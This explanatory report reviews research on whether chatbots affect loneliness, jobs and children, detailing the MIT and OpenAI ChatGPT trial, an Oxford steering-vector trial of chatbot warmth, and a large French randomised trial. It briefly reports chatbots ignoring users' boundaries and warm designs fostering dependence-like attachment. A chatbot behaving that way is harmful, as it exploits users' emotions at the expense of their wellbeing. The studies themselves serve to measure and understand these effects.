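# How AI affects loneliness, work and child development, and what governments can do with the evidence

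## The three questions and how social scientists try to answer them

Artificial intelligence (AI) reached the general public mainly through chatbots, programs that reply in fluent language to whatever a person types or says. OpenAI launched the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. As chatbots have spread, governments have come under pressure to deal with their effects on everyday life, apart from concerns about wrong answers and criminal misuse. Three claims dominate that debate: that chatbots change how lonely people are, that automation is closing off work, especially for people starting out, and that growing up with AI changes how children learn and form relationships. Psychologists, economists and education researchers have studied all three using very different methods, and their results often seem to conflict.

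A government weighing a law on any of these needs to know whether AI makes things better or worse, by how much, and for whom, because an average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a few people. It also needs to know whether AI causes the effect or is only correlated with it, and whether a rule would change anything. If chatting with an AI late at night makes fourteen-year-olds lonelier, for example, an age limit won't help those who get around it by entering a false year of birth.

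### Claim and counterclaim

Researchers define loneliness as the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and those they want. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant (many laws say "companion chatbot"). AI companions might reduce loneliness because they are available at any hour and cost little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), forty experts who advise the United Nations, concluded that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does. But AI companions may also cause displacement, which means AI taking the place of something people would otherwise have done. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being.

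The same dispute extends to AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT that people use mainly for information, writing and other tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, explain how assistants could either leave people more time for friends by finishing chores faster, or reduce human contact by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked a colleague or relative.

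The debate about work is over whether AI removes jobs or changes them. An accountancy firm whose software halves the time for a tax return can take on twice the clients or do the same returns with half the staff, depending largely on demand. The effect also depends on which tasks AI automates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which automating the expert parts of a job opens it to more people at lower pay, while automating the novice parts raises pay but reduces the number of jobs. Economists also disagree about the future because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than a person, and whether new kinds of work will appear. According to the UN's panel, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were of kinds that had appeared since 1945, which supports the optimists. But new jobs may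 not go to the people who lost the old ones, and they may not be good jobs.

The hope for children is that AI could give every pupil a patient tutor who teaches at the pupil's own level. The fear is "cognitive offloading", where children hand mental work to a tool and so practise it less. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to spot tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after the introduction of AI support. A child who relies on AI might never build such a skill in the first place, though a result for trained adults can only suggest what might happen in a classroom. The panel also raises the concern that talking toys could displace the human contact that early development depends on.

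Different ministries usually handle these questions, but the questions overlap. A job provides daily contact with other people as well as pay. For many people, a first job is also the step into adulthood, when they leave a parent's home and learn to be useful to strangers. If automation leads employers to hire fewer beginners, some young people may become lonelier, and a health survey may record this without anyone connecting it to automation. Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends or time watching television. These overlaps also make the evidence harder to interpret. A survey that finds young adults lonelier in 2026 than in 2022 cannot show whether companion apps, a weak job market or something unrelated is responsible.

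### How many people use AI, and for what

Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users. By July the UN's panel counted over a billion people using conversational AI every week, and in August OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than a billion for ChatGPT alone. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under a tenth in many poorer countries. By the middle of 2025, 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI, up from 30% the previous December.

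People use ChatGPT for more ordinary purposes than the public debate suggests. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted more than a million conversations from personal accounts by topic. Practical guidance was the most common, with 28.8% of messages, followed by seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%.

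Those small shares can still represent many messages and many people. At the daily volume reported in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 1.9% is some 47 million messages a day. A share of messages also differs from a share of people. If every user sent a hundred messages a week and two of them were about a marriage or a friendship, the share of messages would be 2% even though every user had sent some. The UN's panel estimates that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy and companionship. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in a much smaller group, about 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in a given week, or roughly a million out of 700 million. None of these ChatGPT figures covers dedicated companion apps, some of which have tens of millions of users.

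The 1.9% figure is also getting old, since it covers use only up to July 2025. OpenAI still publishes the series, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026. OpenAI's August commentary still listed guidance, writing and information-seeking as the top uses. Multimedia was growing fastest and made up 7.8% of messages, but the commentary didn't include a figure for relationships. Other evidence points towards more personal use. Axios, in *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), reported a steady fall in work-related messages on consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025. Among the American ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues recruited, relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversation topics.

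A September 2026 paper with the same main title as the Chatterji study reports a much higher number. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that "expressive" ones grew over three years to a fifth or more of the total. An expressive conversation combines a personal disclosure with a concrete request. If a student writes that she is terrified of failing and wants a revision plan, her conversation could count as expressive, while a count by topic would probably classify it as tutoring. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant. They increasingly treated it as a companion too, but rarely except by voice. The best reading at the end of 2026 is that purely personal conversation remains a small part of assistant use, that feelings come into a good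 deal of the rest, and that the share is probably rising.

### Measuring loneliness, and proving a cause

Researchers usually measure loneliness with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in 1978. The full scale has twenty items, but large surveys often use three, which ask how often a person feels that they lack companionship, feels left out, and feels isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9.

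Social isolation differs from loneliness. It means having little contact with other people, and researchers measure it by counting things such as meals eaten alone or meetings with friends. A hypothetical widow of eighty who eats six dinners a week alone, and likes it that way, is isolated but might score only 3 on the loneliness questionnaire. Her grandson, who eats every night with his three flatmates, might score 8. If an AI companion lowered his score to 6 but he started eating dinner in his room, a study that used only the questionnaire would record a success and miss his growing isolation.

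Suppose a survey finds that companion users average 6.5 on that scale and everyone else averages 5. The app could have made its users lonelier. Or they could have averaged 7 before they downloaded it, and downloaded it because they were lonely, in which case their loneliness has fallen. The second explanation is an example of self-selection, which means that people choose their own level of AI use, so users differ from non-users before AI has had any effect. Adjusting for income, age and health helps, but only with the differences that researchers measured.

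A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. If a coin is tossed for each of a thousand adults, about five hundred will go into a group that gets a companion app for a month and the rest into a group that does not. Sociable and unsociable people will each be split roughly evenly between the two groups. If the app group averages 5.4 at the end and the other group 5.6, the difference of 0.2 points is the effect of assignment, which economists and doctors call the "intention-to-treat effect". The comparison keeps everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they complied.

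Suppose only half of the app group ever opened the app. If it did nothing for those who ignored it, and nobody in the other group got hold of it, then it improved the scores of those who opened it by an average of 0.4 points. A health service thinking of offering the app to everyone should look at the 0.2-point average effect across the whole app group, because half of the people offered it in real life will ignore it too. Someone deciding whether to use the app should look at the 0.4. Researchers must not drop the people who never opened the app and compare the rest with the whole of the other group, because that reintroduces self-selection.

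To judge the size of a 0.2-point effect and compare it with results from questionnaires with different ranges, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. If loneliness scores here typically lie about 2 points from the average, the effect is a tenth of an SD. That would move a person in the middle of the group from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The average would change by the same amount if one person in five improved one answer by one step. Zhao and colleagues found a difference of about this size when people gave up AI. Few people would notice a change this small. But the same average could also come from a change of a full SD for one person in ten and none for the others, and a government would want to know whether the effect is spread evenly or concentrated in a few people.

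Random assignment can still put a few more cheerful people in one group by chance. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, they call the result not statistically significant, but this does not show that there is no effect. A team that tests twenty outcomes at the usual threshold should expect about one to look significant by chance alone. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results, makes it harder to report only that one.

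Attrition, when people drop out of a study before it ends, can undo the benefits of random assignment. Suppose 500 people are assigned to use an app, and 100 of them find that it makes them miserable, delete it and stop answering the surveys. The results from the remaining 400 will make the app look better than it is.

A trial that gives people a new app measures its effect on beginners, but many of the people governments worry about have used AI for years. To study them, researchers run deactivation experiments, which are randomised trials that pay existing users to stop using a technology for a set time. These experiments measure the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. Most trials of either kind last for weeks. They also compare individuals while everyone else carries on as before, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a whole school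 or profession takes up AI at once.

### Measuring work

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to countries, so labour economists look for groups that it should have affected differently. They sort occupations by AI exposure, a score for the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is already doing. In an invented example, an accounts clerk has ten tasks, of which AI could do seven, and scores 0.7, while a roofer scores 0.1. Bengio and colleagues cite one estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. These figures are not a forecast of job losses, because a clerk can have a high score whether AI replaces them or makes them more productive.

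The scores also disagree with one another. In its review of this research, Brookings, a think tank in Washington, separates exposure from usage, which is how much people in an occupation work with AI today. It notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage. A study's answer can therefore depend on which list it uses.

Once they have a score, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a town had 100 young clerks and 100 young roofers in 2022, and 85 clerks and 95 roofers in 2025. AI hardly affects roofing, so economists using this method assume that the number of clerks would also have fallen by 5 without AI, and they attribute the remaining drop of 10 to AI.

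This method depends on that assumption. If interest rates rose in 2022 and firms that employ clerks cut back more than firms that mend roofs, then some of the 10 is due to interest rates rather than AI. Brookings lists other possible causes that could also line up with AI exposure, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant labour. Economists can check whether the two occupations moved together in the years before AI arrived, and can compare workers within the same firm. These checks reduce the doubt, but random assignment would remove nearly all of it. Firms' own explanations are poor evidence, as Brookings points out, because a chief executive looks better blaming AI for layoffs than admitting to having hired too many people.

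### Where AI governance bodies put these effects

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. It is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on over 100 experts, and by design makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition divides the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Work has its own chapter under systemic risks. AI companions are covered under "risks to human autonomy", along with the loss of critical thinking and excessive trust in machines, so loneliness is treated as a matter of autonomy as well as health. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on companions early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness, others find that companions reduce it, and others find no measurable effect on social health. Children's learning gets one short passage,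 on the difficulty of telling a temporary adjustment from a lasting change in skills and habits.

The UN's panel devotes more space to children, in a chapter on flourishing, autonomy and child safety that also covers AI companions. It says current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on employment. It also says that existing evidence on individuals comes from single points in time, with little on how effects build up.

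Both bodies call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The two mistakes are not always equally serious. A state can repeal a badly drafted disclosure rule for chatbots within a year or two, but a child who misses the age at which others learn to read or make friends cannot easily catch up. The UN's panel has put AI and child safety on its list of possible subjects for a separate brief.

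## The MIT and OpenAI trial: 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of chatbots and loneliness. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Press coverage focused on the finding that heavier users were lonelier. But participants chose how long to chat rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so this finding doesn't show that heavier use caused loneliness.

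### The design

The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ordinary text version of ChatGPT, a neutral voice instructed to be professional, or an engaging voice instructed to be warmer and more expressive. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Others received a new personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were grateful for, and the rest received a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers meant the personal prompts to resemble use of an AI companion and the non-personal ones to resemble use of an AI assistant. The three versions and three kinds of conversation made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

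They measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

| Outcome | What a high score means | Scale | Average near the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling alone or cut off | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialisation | More contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress when apart from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Compulsive use that damages health or social life | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

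The last two averages are from the end of the first week, because people cannot depend on a chatbot before using it. Both are close to the bottom of the scale. The participants were 40 years old on average and 72% had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers or committed users of companion chatbots.

People used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. The lightest user averaged 1 minute and the heaviest almost 28. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes, the neutral-voice group 5.6 and the engaging-voice group 6.2. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the version must have caused the difference, perhaps only because speaking takes longer than typing.

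### Heavier use and worse outcomes

People who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, had less contact with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Because participants chose how long to chat, these patterns could appear even if AI did no harm.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for everyone's starting score, which accounts for people who were already lonelier when the trial began but not for people whose lives changed during the month. Suppose 100 people all start with a loneliness score of 2 and talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. In the second week, 20 of them break up with a partner, their scores rise to 3, and they start talking to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day. Nothing changes for the other 80. The people who used ChatGPT more finish a point lonelier, even though ChatGPT didn't make them lonelier. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't remove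 this difference, because everyone started at 2.

The data would look the same if the longer chats had made those 20 people lonely. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty. Both explanations may be partly right. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. OpenAI described the links with longer use as correlations rather than causes, and Cathy Mengying Fang, the lead author, made a similar point to the press. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

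A daily time limit set by a government should help if long sessions make people lonely. But if people chat more because a break-up has made them lonely, the limit would take away something they were using to get through the evening.

### How the result changed between versions

The trial is suited to testing whether the form of the chatbot or the kind of conversation changes people's outcomes. MIT Media Lab said the researchers preregistered the trial and designed it to identify these causal effects.

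The March 2025 version reported several such effects. Among people who had spent the same amount of time chatting, the two voice groups were less lonely than the text group by 0.03 to 0.04 points, about a twentieth of an SD. They were also less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. These advantages were smaller among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent.

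The abstract of a later version, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. It still links heavier use, which it describes as voluntary, to worse outcomes. That correlation became the main result, whereas the earlier version had also reported several small differences between the randomised conditions.

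The abstract doesn't give a reason for the change, but the March analysis had a weakness that could have created the voice effect. It compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, but people chose that time after the trial began, and their choice depended partly on which version they had. This reintroduced self-selection. Five minutes a day was more than average for the text group and less than average for the engaging-voice group, so people who chatted for five minutes were keen users in the text group and reluctant ones in the engaging-voice group. If keen users end up 0.03 points lonelier for every minute above their group's average, purely because of the sort of people they are, the text group would look about 0.05 points lonelier than the engaging-voice group at equal times, even if the two versions had the same effect. That is at least as big as the loneliness difference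 in the March version.

The number of comparisons may also have contributed. Comparing two voices with text, and two kinds of prompt with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes takes sixteen tests, not counting any tests of how the differences varied with time. But some of the March differences were too strong statistically for chance across sixteen tests to explain them fully.

A finding of "no significant effects" doesn't rule out small ones. Each version of ChatGPT had about 327 users, and their loneliness scores changed little over the month. By a rough calculation, the trial would usually have detected a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between versions, but would often have missed a smaller one.

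In the March analysis, automated classifiers labelled 47% of the text version's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. They flagged the engaging voice for ignoring a user's boundaries in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text, possibly because voice systems interrupt people. These differences had no detectable effect on how people felt after four weeks.

### What a trial without a chatbot-free group can't show

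Averaged over all nine conditions, loneliness fell by 0.02 points during the month, and so did socialisation. Every participant used a chatbot, so nobody knows how these people would have changed without one. If loneliness rose by 0.1 points over those weeks among similar people who didn't use a chatbot, then ChatGPT helped. If it fell by 0.1 points among them because of holidays or better weather, then ChatGPT did harm. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their results compare only different ways of using a chatbot. Other trials, including the French one in the next section, have a group that the researchers didn't assign to a chatbot.

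### OpenAI's analysis of real conversations

OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, with "power users" who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

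Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did. The survey may have missed many of the Advanced Voice Mode users it was meant for, because it was an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website and that mode was at first available only on phones.

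On the platform, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, but in the trial, text conversations were more emotional. The studies counted cues differently, which may explain some of the reversal. Self-selection may also matter, because people on the platform choose voice or text for themselves, and those who want to talk about their feelings may prefer to speak.

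Phang and colleagues' results also show why a trial of ordinary adults can miss serious harm. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, so a random sample of 981 users would include one or two of them.

### A British trial of warmer and colder chatbots

Fang and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner with written instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, controlled it much more finely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings outsiders can modify, and identified a pattern in its internal activity that goes with friendly, self-revealing replies. By adding or subtracting this pattern (a "steering vector") in different amounts, they made five versions, from cold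 and formal to very warm. Users couldn't undo the effect by asking the model to behave differently.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, who each talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters or to debate British policy. About 91% of those who started the study finished it, and the dropout rate didn't differ between versions.

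At first people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was down to 4 points. Over the same month the warm versions produced more attachment. People who used them scored 6 points higher on sadness at the end of the week's conversations and 10 points higher on feeling understood, and they were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the very warm one put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly warmer than Llama's default, close to the level of warmth that had the greatest effect.

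Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as people wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimated that one extra person would develop it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. This classification depends on trends in people's own ratings over four weeks, including one question about sadness. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and it would be normal to feel a little sad at the end of a month of pleasant conversations. The differences between the warm and cold versions are more reliable, because people were assigned to them at random.

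Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The gap between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health, which combined loneliness with social contact (-0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but small effects over a month. People who talked about emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation, and those who talked about emotional matters did no better or worse than this group. But people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison can't establish what a month of chatbot use does compared with almost none.

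Both trials suggest that a chatbot's style has little effect on loneliness within four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also found good evidence that warmth increases attachment. A government that restricts warm chatbots could therefore expect people to become less attached to them, but these trials give no evidence that people would become less lonely.

### Is "emotional dependence" a valid measure?

Some rules on chatbots for minors now target designs that foster emotional dependence, so it matters what researchers mean by the term. Fang and colleagues' scale derives from a questionnaire about dependence on other people. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* (2026) draws on the same source and shows how such a scale can be adapted. The researchers took five statements about relationships with people or robots and replaced the person or robot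 with a language model. The answers agreed closely with one another, which shows that the five statements measure a single thing, but that thing could be fondness, habit or dependence.

A high score may also come from practical need. A translator whose chatbot stops working the night before a deadline will feel distressed and feel that she needs it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence in this way. The March version of Fang and colleagues' paper may show the same problem, because among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more "emotional" dependence than open-ended ones. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) describes research that treats feeling incomplete without AI as a sign of emotional attachment, though the translator might report that feeling too.

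Psychologists define attachment and problematic use more strictly. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if they want to stay close to them, turn to them in distress, draw enough security from them to explore the world, and suffer when separated. Problematic use, which is closer to addiction, means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite harm. The review found meaningful bonds, but no proof of true attachment or of a distinct addiction.

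By those standards, the emotional dependence scale in the MIT and OpenAI trial covers separation and need but not whether the chatbot gives people the confidence to do other things. The separate scale for problematic use comes closer to measuring addiction, and the average score was only 1.20 out of 5. The British trial's sadness measure covers only separation.

The review relies on a rebuilt set of studies that may be incomplete, because the records of the original search were lost. The twelve studies don't prove addiction, but they can't rule it out, particularly in the few heavy users whom most studies miss. The wider literature is not much stronger. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of conversational AI as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

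Better measures would cover behaviour as well as feelings. A fifteen-year-old who says she would miss her chatbot may just enjoy it. If she has tried to cut down and failed, or is losing sleep and dropping friends to keep talking to it, a regulator has much better grounds for concern.

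## The French trial: 12,365 adults and a daily personal conversation with AI

Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, a trial that economists in Paris ran in early 2026 can show whether a month of chatting with AI leaves people lonelier than an ordinary month would have. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The half asked to talk to AI ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other half, and ate dinner alone more often.

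Technology companies have promoted the idea that chatbots could help people who want more social connection. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made this argument, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a report for *Fortune* (Osmonbekov, 2026). With 12,365 participants, the French trial is one of the largest causal tests of the idea so far.

### What the researchers thought might happen

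Before the daily conversations began, the researchers published a plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that set out competing predictions, including two about people's feelings. Talking to an AI might support people by helping them put a worry into words and responding to it, in which case loneliness and depression should fall. Or it might encourage rumination, going over a problem repeatedly without resolving it.

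A man who has quarrelled with his brother might talk to a chatbot about it. If the support account is right, the conversation helps him work out what upset him, and he feels better. If the rumination account is right, he describes the quarrel again every evening, and by the fourth week he thinks about it more than he did at the start.

The other two predictions concerned contact with people. The chatbot might complement human relationships, for example by calming the man down enough to ring his brother. Or it might displace them, as critics of AI companions worry, because once he has told a chatbot about his day he feels less need to tell anyone else. The researchers also wrote in their plan that a chatbot might strengthen a grievance by taking the user's side in a quarrel. They asked people who had discussed a conflict with an AI how far it had favoured them, from 0 (entirely on the other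 people's side) to 10 (entirely on the user's side).

Because a chatbot could reduce loneliness and increase isolation at the same time, the trial measured both. The researchers wrote that they couldn't determine the direction of the effects from theory.

### The design

Bilendi, a survey company, recruited the participants from its online panel. After they answered a first survey, the survey software randomly assigned each of them to one of the two groups. They answered a second survey about four weeks later. The trial's entry in a public registry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), placed those four weeks between late January and the end of February.

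The trial's *Questionnaire* includes the instructions for both groups. People in the AI group could use any tool, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral's chatbot, and talk for any length of time. The researchers suggested subjects such as their day, feelings, goals and worries, and offered a short video to anyone who hadn't used AI before. They never saw the conversations. Participants counted the days on which they did the task, and received a bonus for finishing the study and reporting the total.

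People in the comparison group could use AI as they normally did, but they also had to record each day whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters. Keeping a daily record can change how people behave, so it was sensible to have both groups keep one. Some people in the comparison group were confiding in chatbots, so the trial measures the effect of having more personal conversations with AI than usual. It probably understates the difference between having many such conversations and having none.

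The researchers measured loneliness with the three-item UCLA scale and a question about how lonely people had felt over the past two weeks, from 0 to 10. They also asked about life satisfaction, and about happiness and depression the day before, all from 0 to 10. To measure isolation, they asked people how many times in the past seven days they had eaten lunch alone, eaten dinner alone, and met friends or relatives from outside their household.

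The planned analysis estimated the effect of assignment, adjusting for each person's starting score. It also used a stricter threshold for significance because there were multiple outcomes.

### Pleasant conversations and a lonelier month

On average, the results match the rumination and substitution predictions. Fréget and colleagues describe the effects as consistently adverse across types of outcome. Osmonbekov reports that people in the AI group also saw less of friends and family in person.

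But on average, participants rated the conversations as pleasant. The plan had suggested that some people might find them less pleasant if rumination was the problem. A person can apparently enjoy each conversation and still be worse off at the end of the month. If so, the ratings and reviews that companies collect from users are poor evidence about loneliness.

Osmonbekov writes that people in the AI group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the comparison group did. That comparison is weak because people who hadn't had any personal conversations with an AI could answer "not applicable", so the comparison group's ratings came only from people who had chosen to confide in a chatbot. The questionnaire also had no question comparing a chatbot with a person, so the trial doesn't show that people preferred AI to human conversation.

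The trial can't show why people became lonelier. Fréget told *Fortune* he could imagine that some conversations reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making people less inclined to go out or call somebody. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't see the conversations. They also measured feelings and dinners at the same time, so eating alone may have made people feel lonely, or feeling low may have led them to eat alone.

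### How large is the effect?

The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and in a trial this large a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Because they recruited more people than planned, they could probably detect slightly smaller effects. The reported effects could therefore be too small for any individual to notice, or they could be larger.

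If the standard deviation of UCLA loneliness scores is about 2 points, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations is 0.12 points, equivalent to about one person in eight changing one answer by one step. If the standard deviation of dinners eaten alone is about 2.5 a week, the same effect is 0.15 dinners, equivalent to about one person in seven eating one more dinner alone each week.

The second figure would matter to a government even though it is small. If a health ministry persuaded five million people to confide in a chatbot every day, and they ate an average of 0.15 more dinners alone each week, that would add up to 750,000 a week. The same average could come from one person in twenty eating alone three more times a week. The researchers planned to check whether effects differed by age, sex, relationship status, remote working and how lonely people were at the start, which could help show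 who is most affected.

Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation when people gave up AI assistants. This points the same way, although their participants used AI mostly for practical tasks.

### Could something else explain the result?

Random assignment rules out self-selection, but other problems remain.

Participants knew which group they were in and that the survey was about uses of AI, so their expectations may have affected their answers. Those who had read that chatbots make people lonely might have reported more loneliness, but many people think confiding in someone helps, and they might have reported less. Expectations are less likely to bias a count of last week's dinners than a rating of feelings, so the increase in solitary dinners is some reassurance, although the dinners were also self-reported.

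Participants also reported how often they had talked to the AI, and the bonus may have tempted some to exaggerate. This wouldn't bias the estimated effect of assignment, but it would distort any estimate of the effect per conversation. If people claimed twice as many conversations as they had, each real one would have done twice the estimated harm.

Dropout could matter more. By a rough calculation, if an AI group of 4,000 lost its 100 least lonely members and the comparison group lost nobody, the AI group would look lonelier by about 0.06 SD, which is the smallest effect the researchers designed the trial to detect. In a pilot with 1,000 people, they found no difference in dropout between the groups, but a pilot of that size could easily miss a gap of two percentage points. They planned to recalculate the results under the most and least favourable assumptions about the people who left,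 and the finding is weaker if it doesn't hold under both.

The comparison group also had no task in place of the AI conversations. People in the AI group spent time every day thinking about their feelings and worries, and that alone might have made some of them feel worse. A third group that wrote about the same things in a notebook would have shown how much of the effect came from AI.

Finally, people who are told to confide in a chatbot may differ from those who choose to. CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre that studies living conditions, found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI that they used for psychological support or considered a friend or lover, and that such use was associated with loneliness and psychological distress. The trial changed little for anyone who already confided in AI every day, so its results come mainly from people who would otherwise have done so less often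 or not at all. They may have found the task a chore. The results are a good guide to what would happen if a health service recommended daily AI conversations to everyone, but a much weaker guide to what would happen if a regulator took a companion app away from someone who had sought it out.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. In one experiment, they assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that pretended to be human. Everyone rated their loneliness immediately before and after.

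On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who talked to the AI companion and by 7.1 among those who talked to a person. It fell by 3.1 among people who watched YouTube, a change that was not statistically significant, and rose by 4.9 among those the researchers had told to sit without any device, person or pet. Few people do that voluntarily, and almost any activity would seem to relieve loneliness by comparison.

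The groups were also small, with 54 people in the AI companion group and 46 in the human one, after the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension question. The results held when they included those people. With so few participants, though, "on par with a person" means only that the trial couldn't detect a difference between the two. People in the human group also talked to a stranger on the internet, not a friend.

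In a second experiment, one group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and another only answered questions about loneliness once a day. Loneliness in the chatbot group fell after each session, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. On most days, people who had just finished a session were less lonely than the comparison group.

The relief may not have lasted until the next day. The comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their sessions over the week, so they seem to have started each session about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), describes the reductions as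 momentary.

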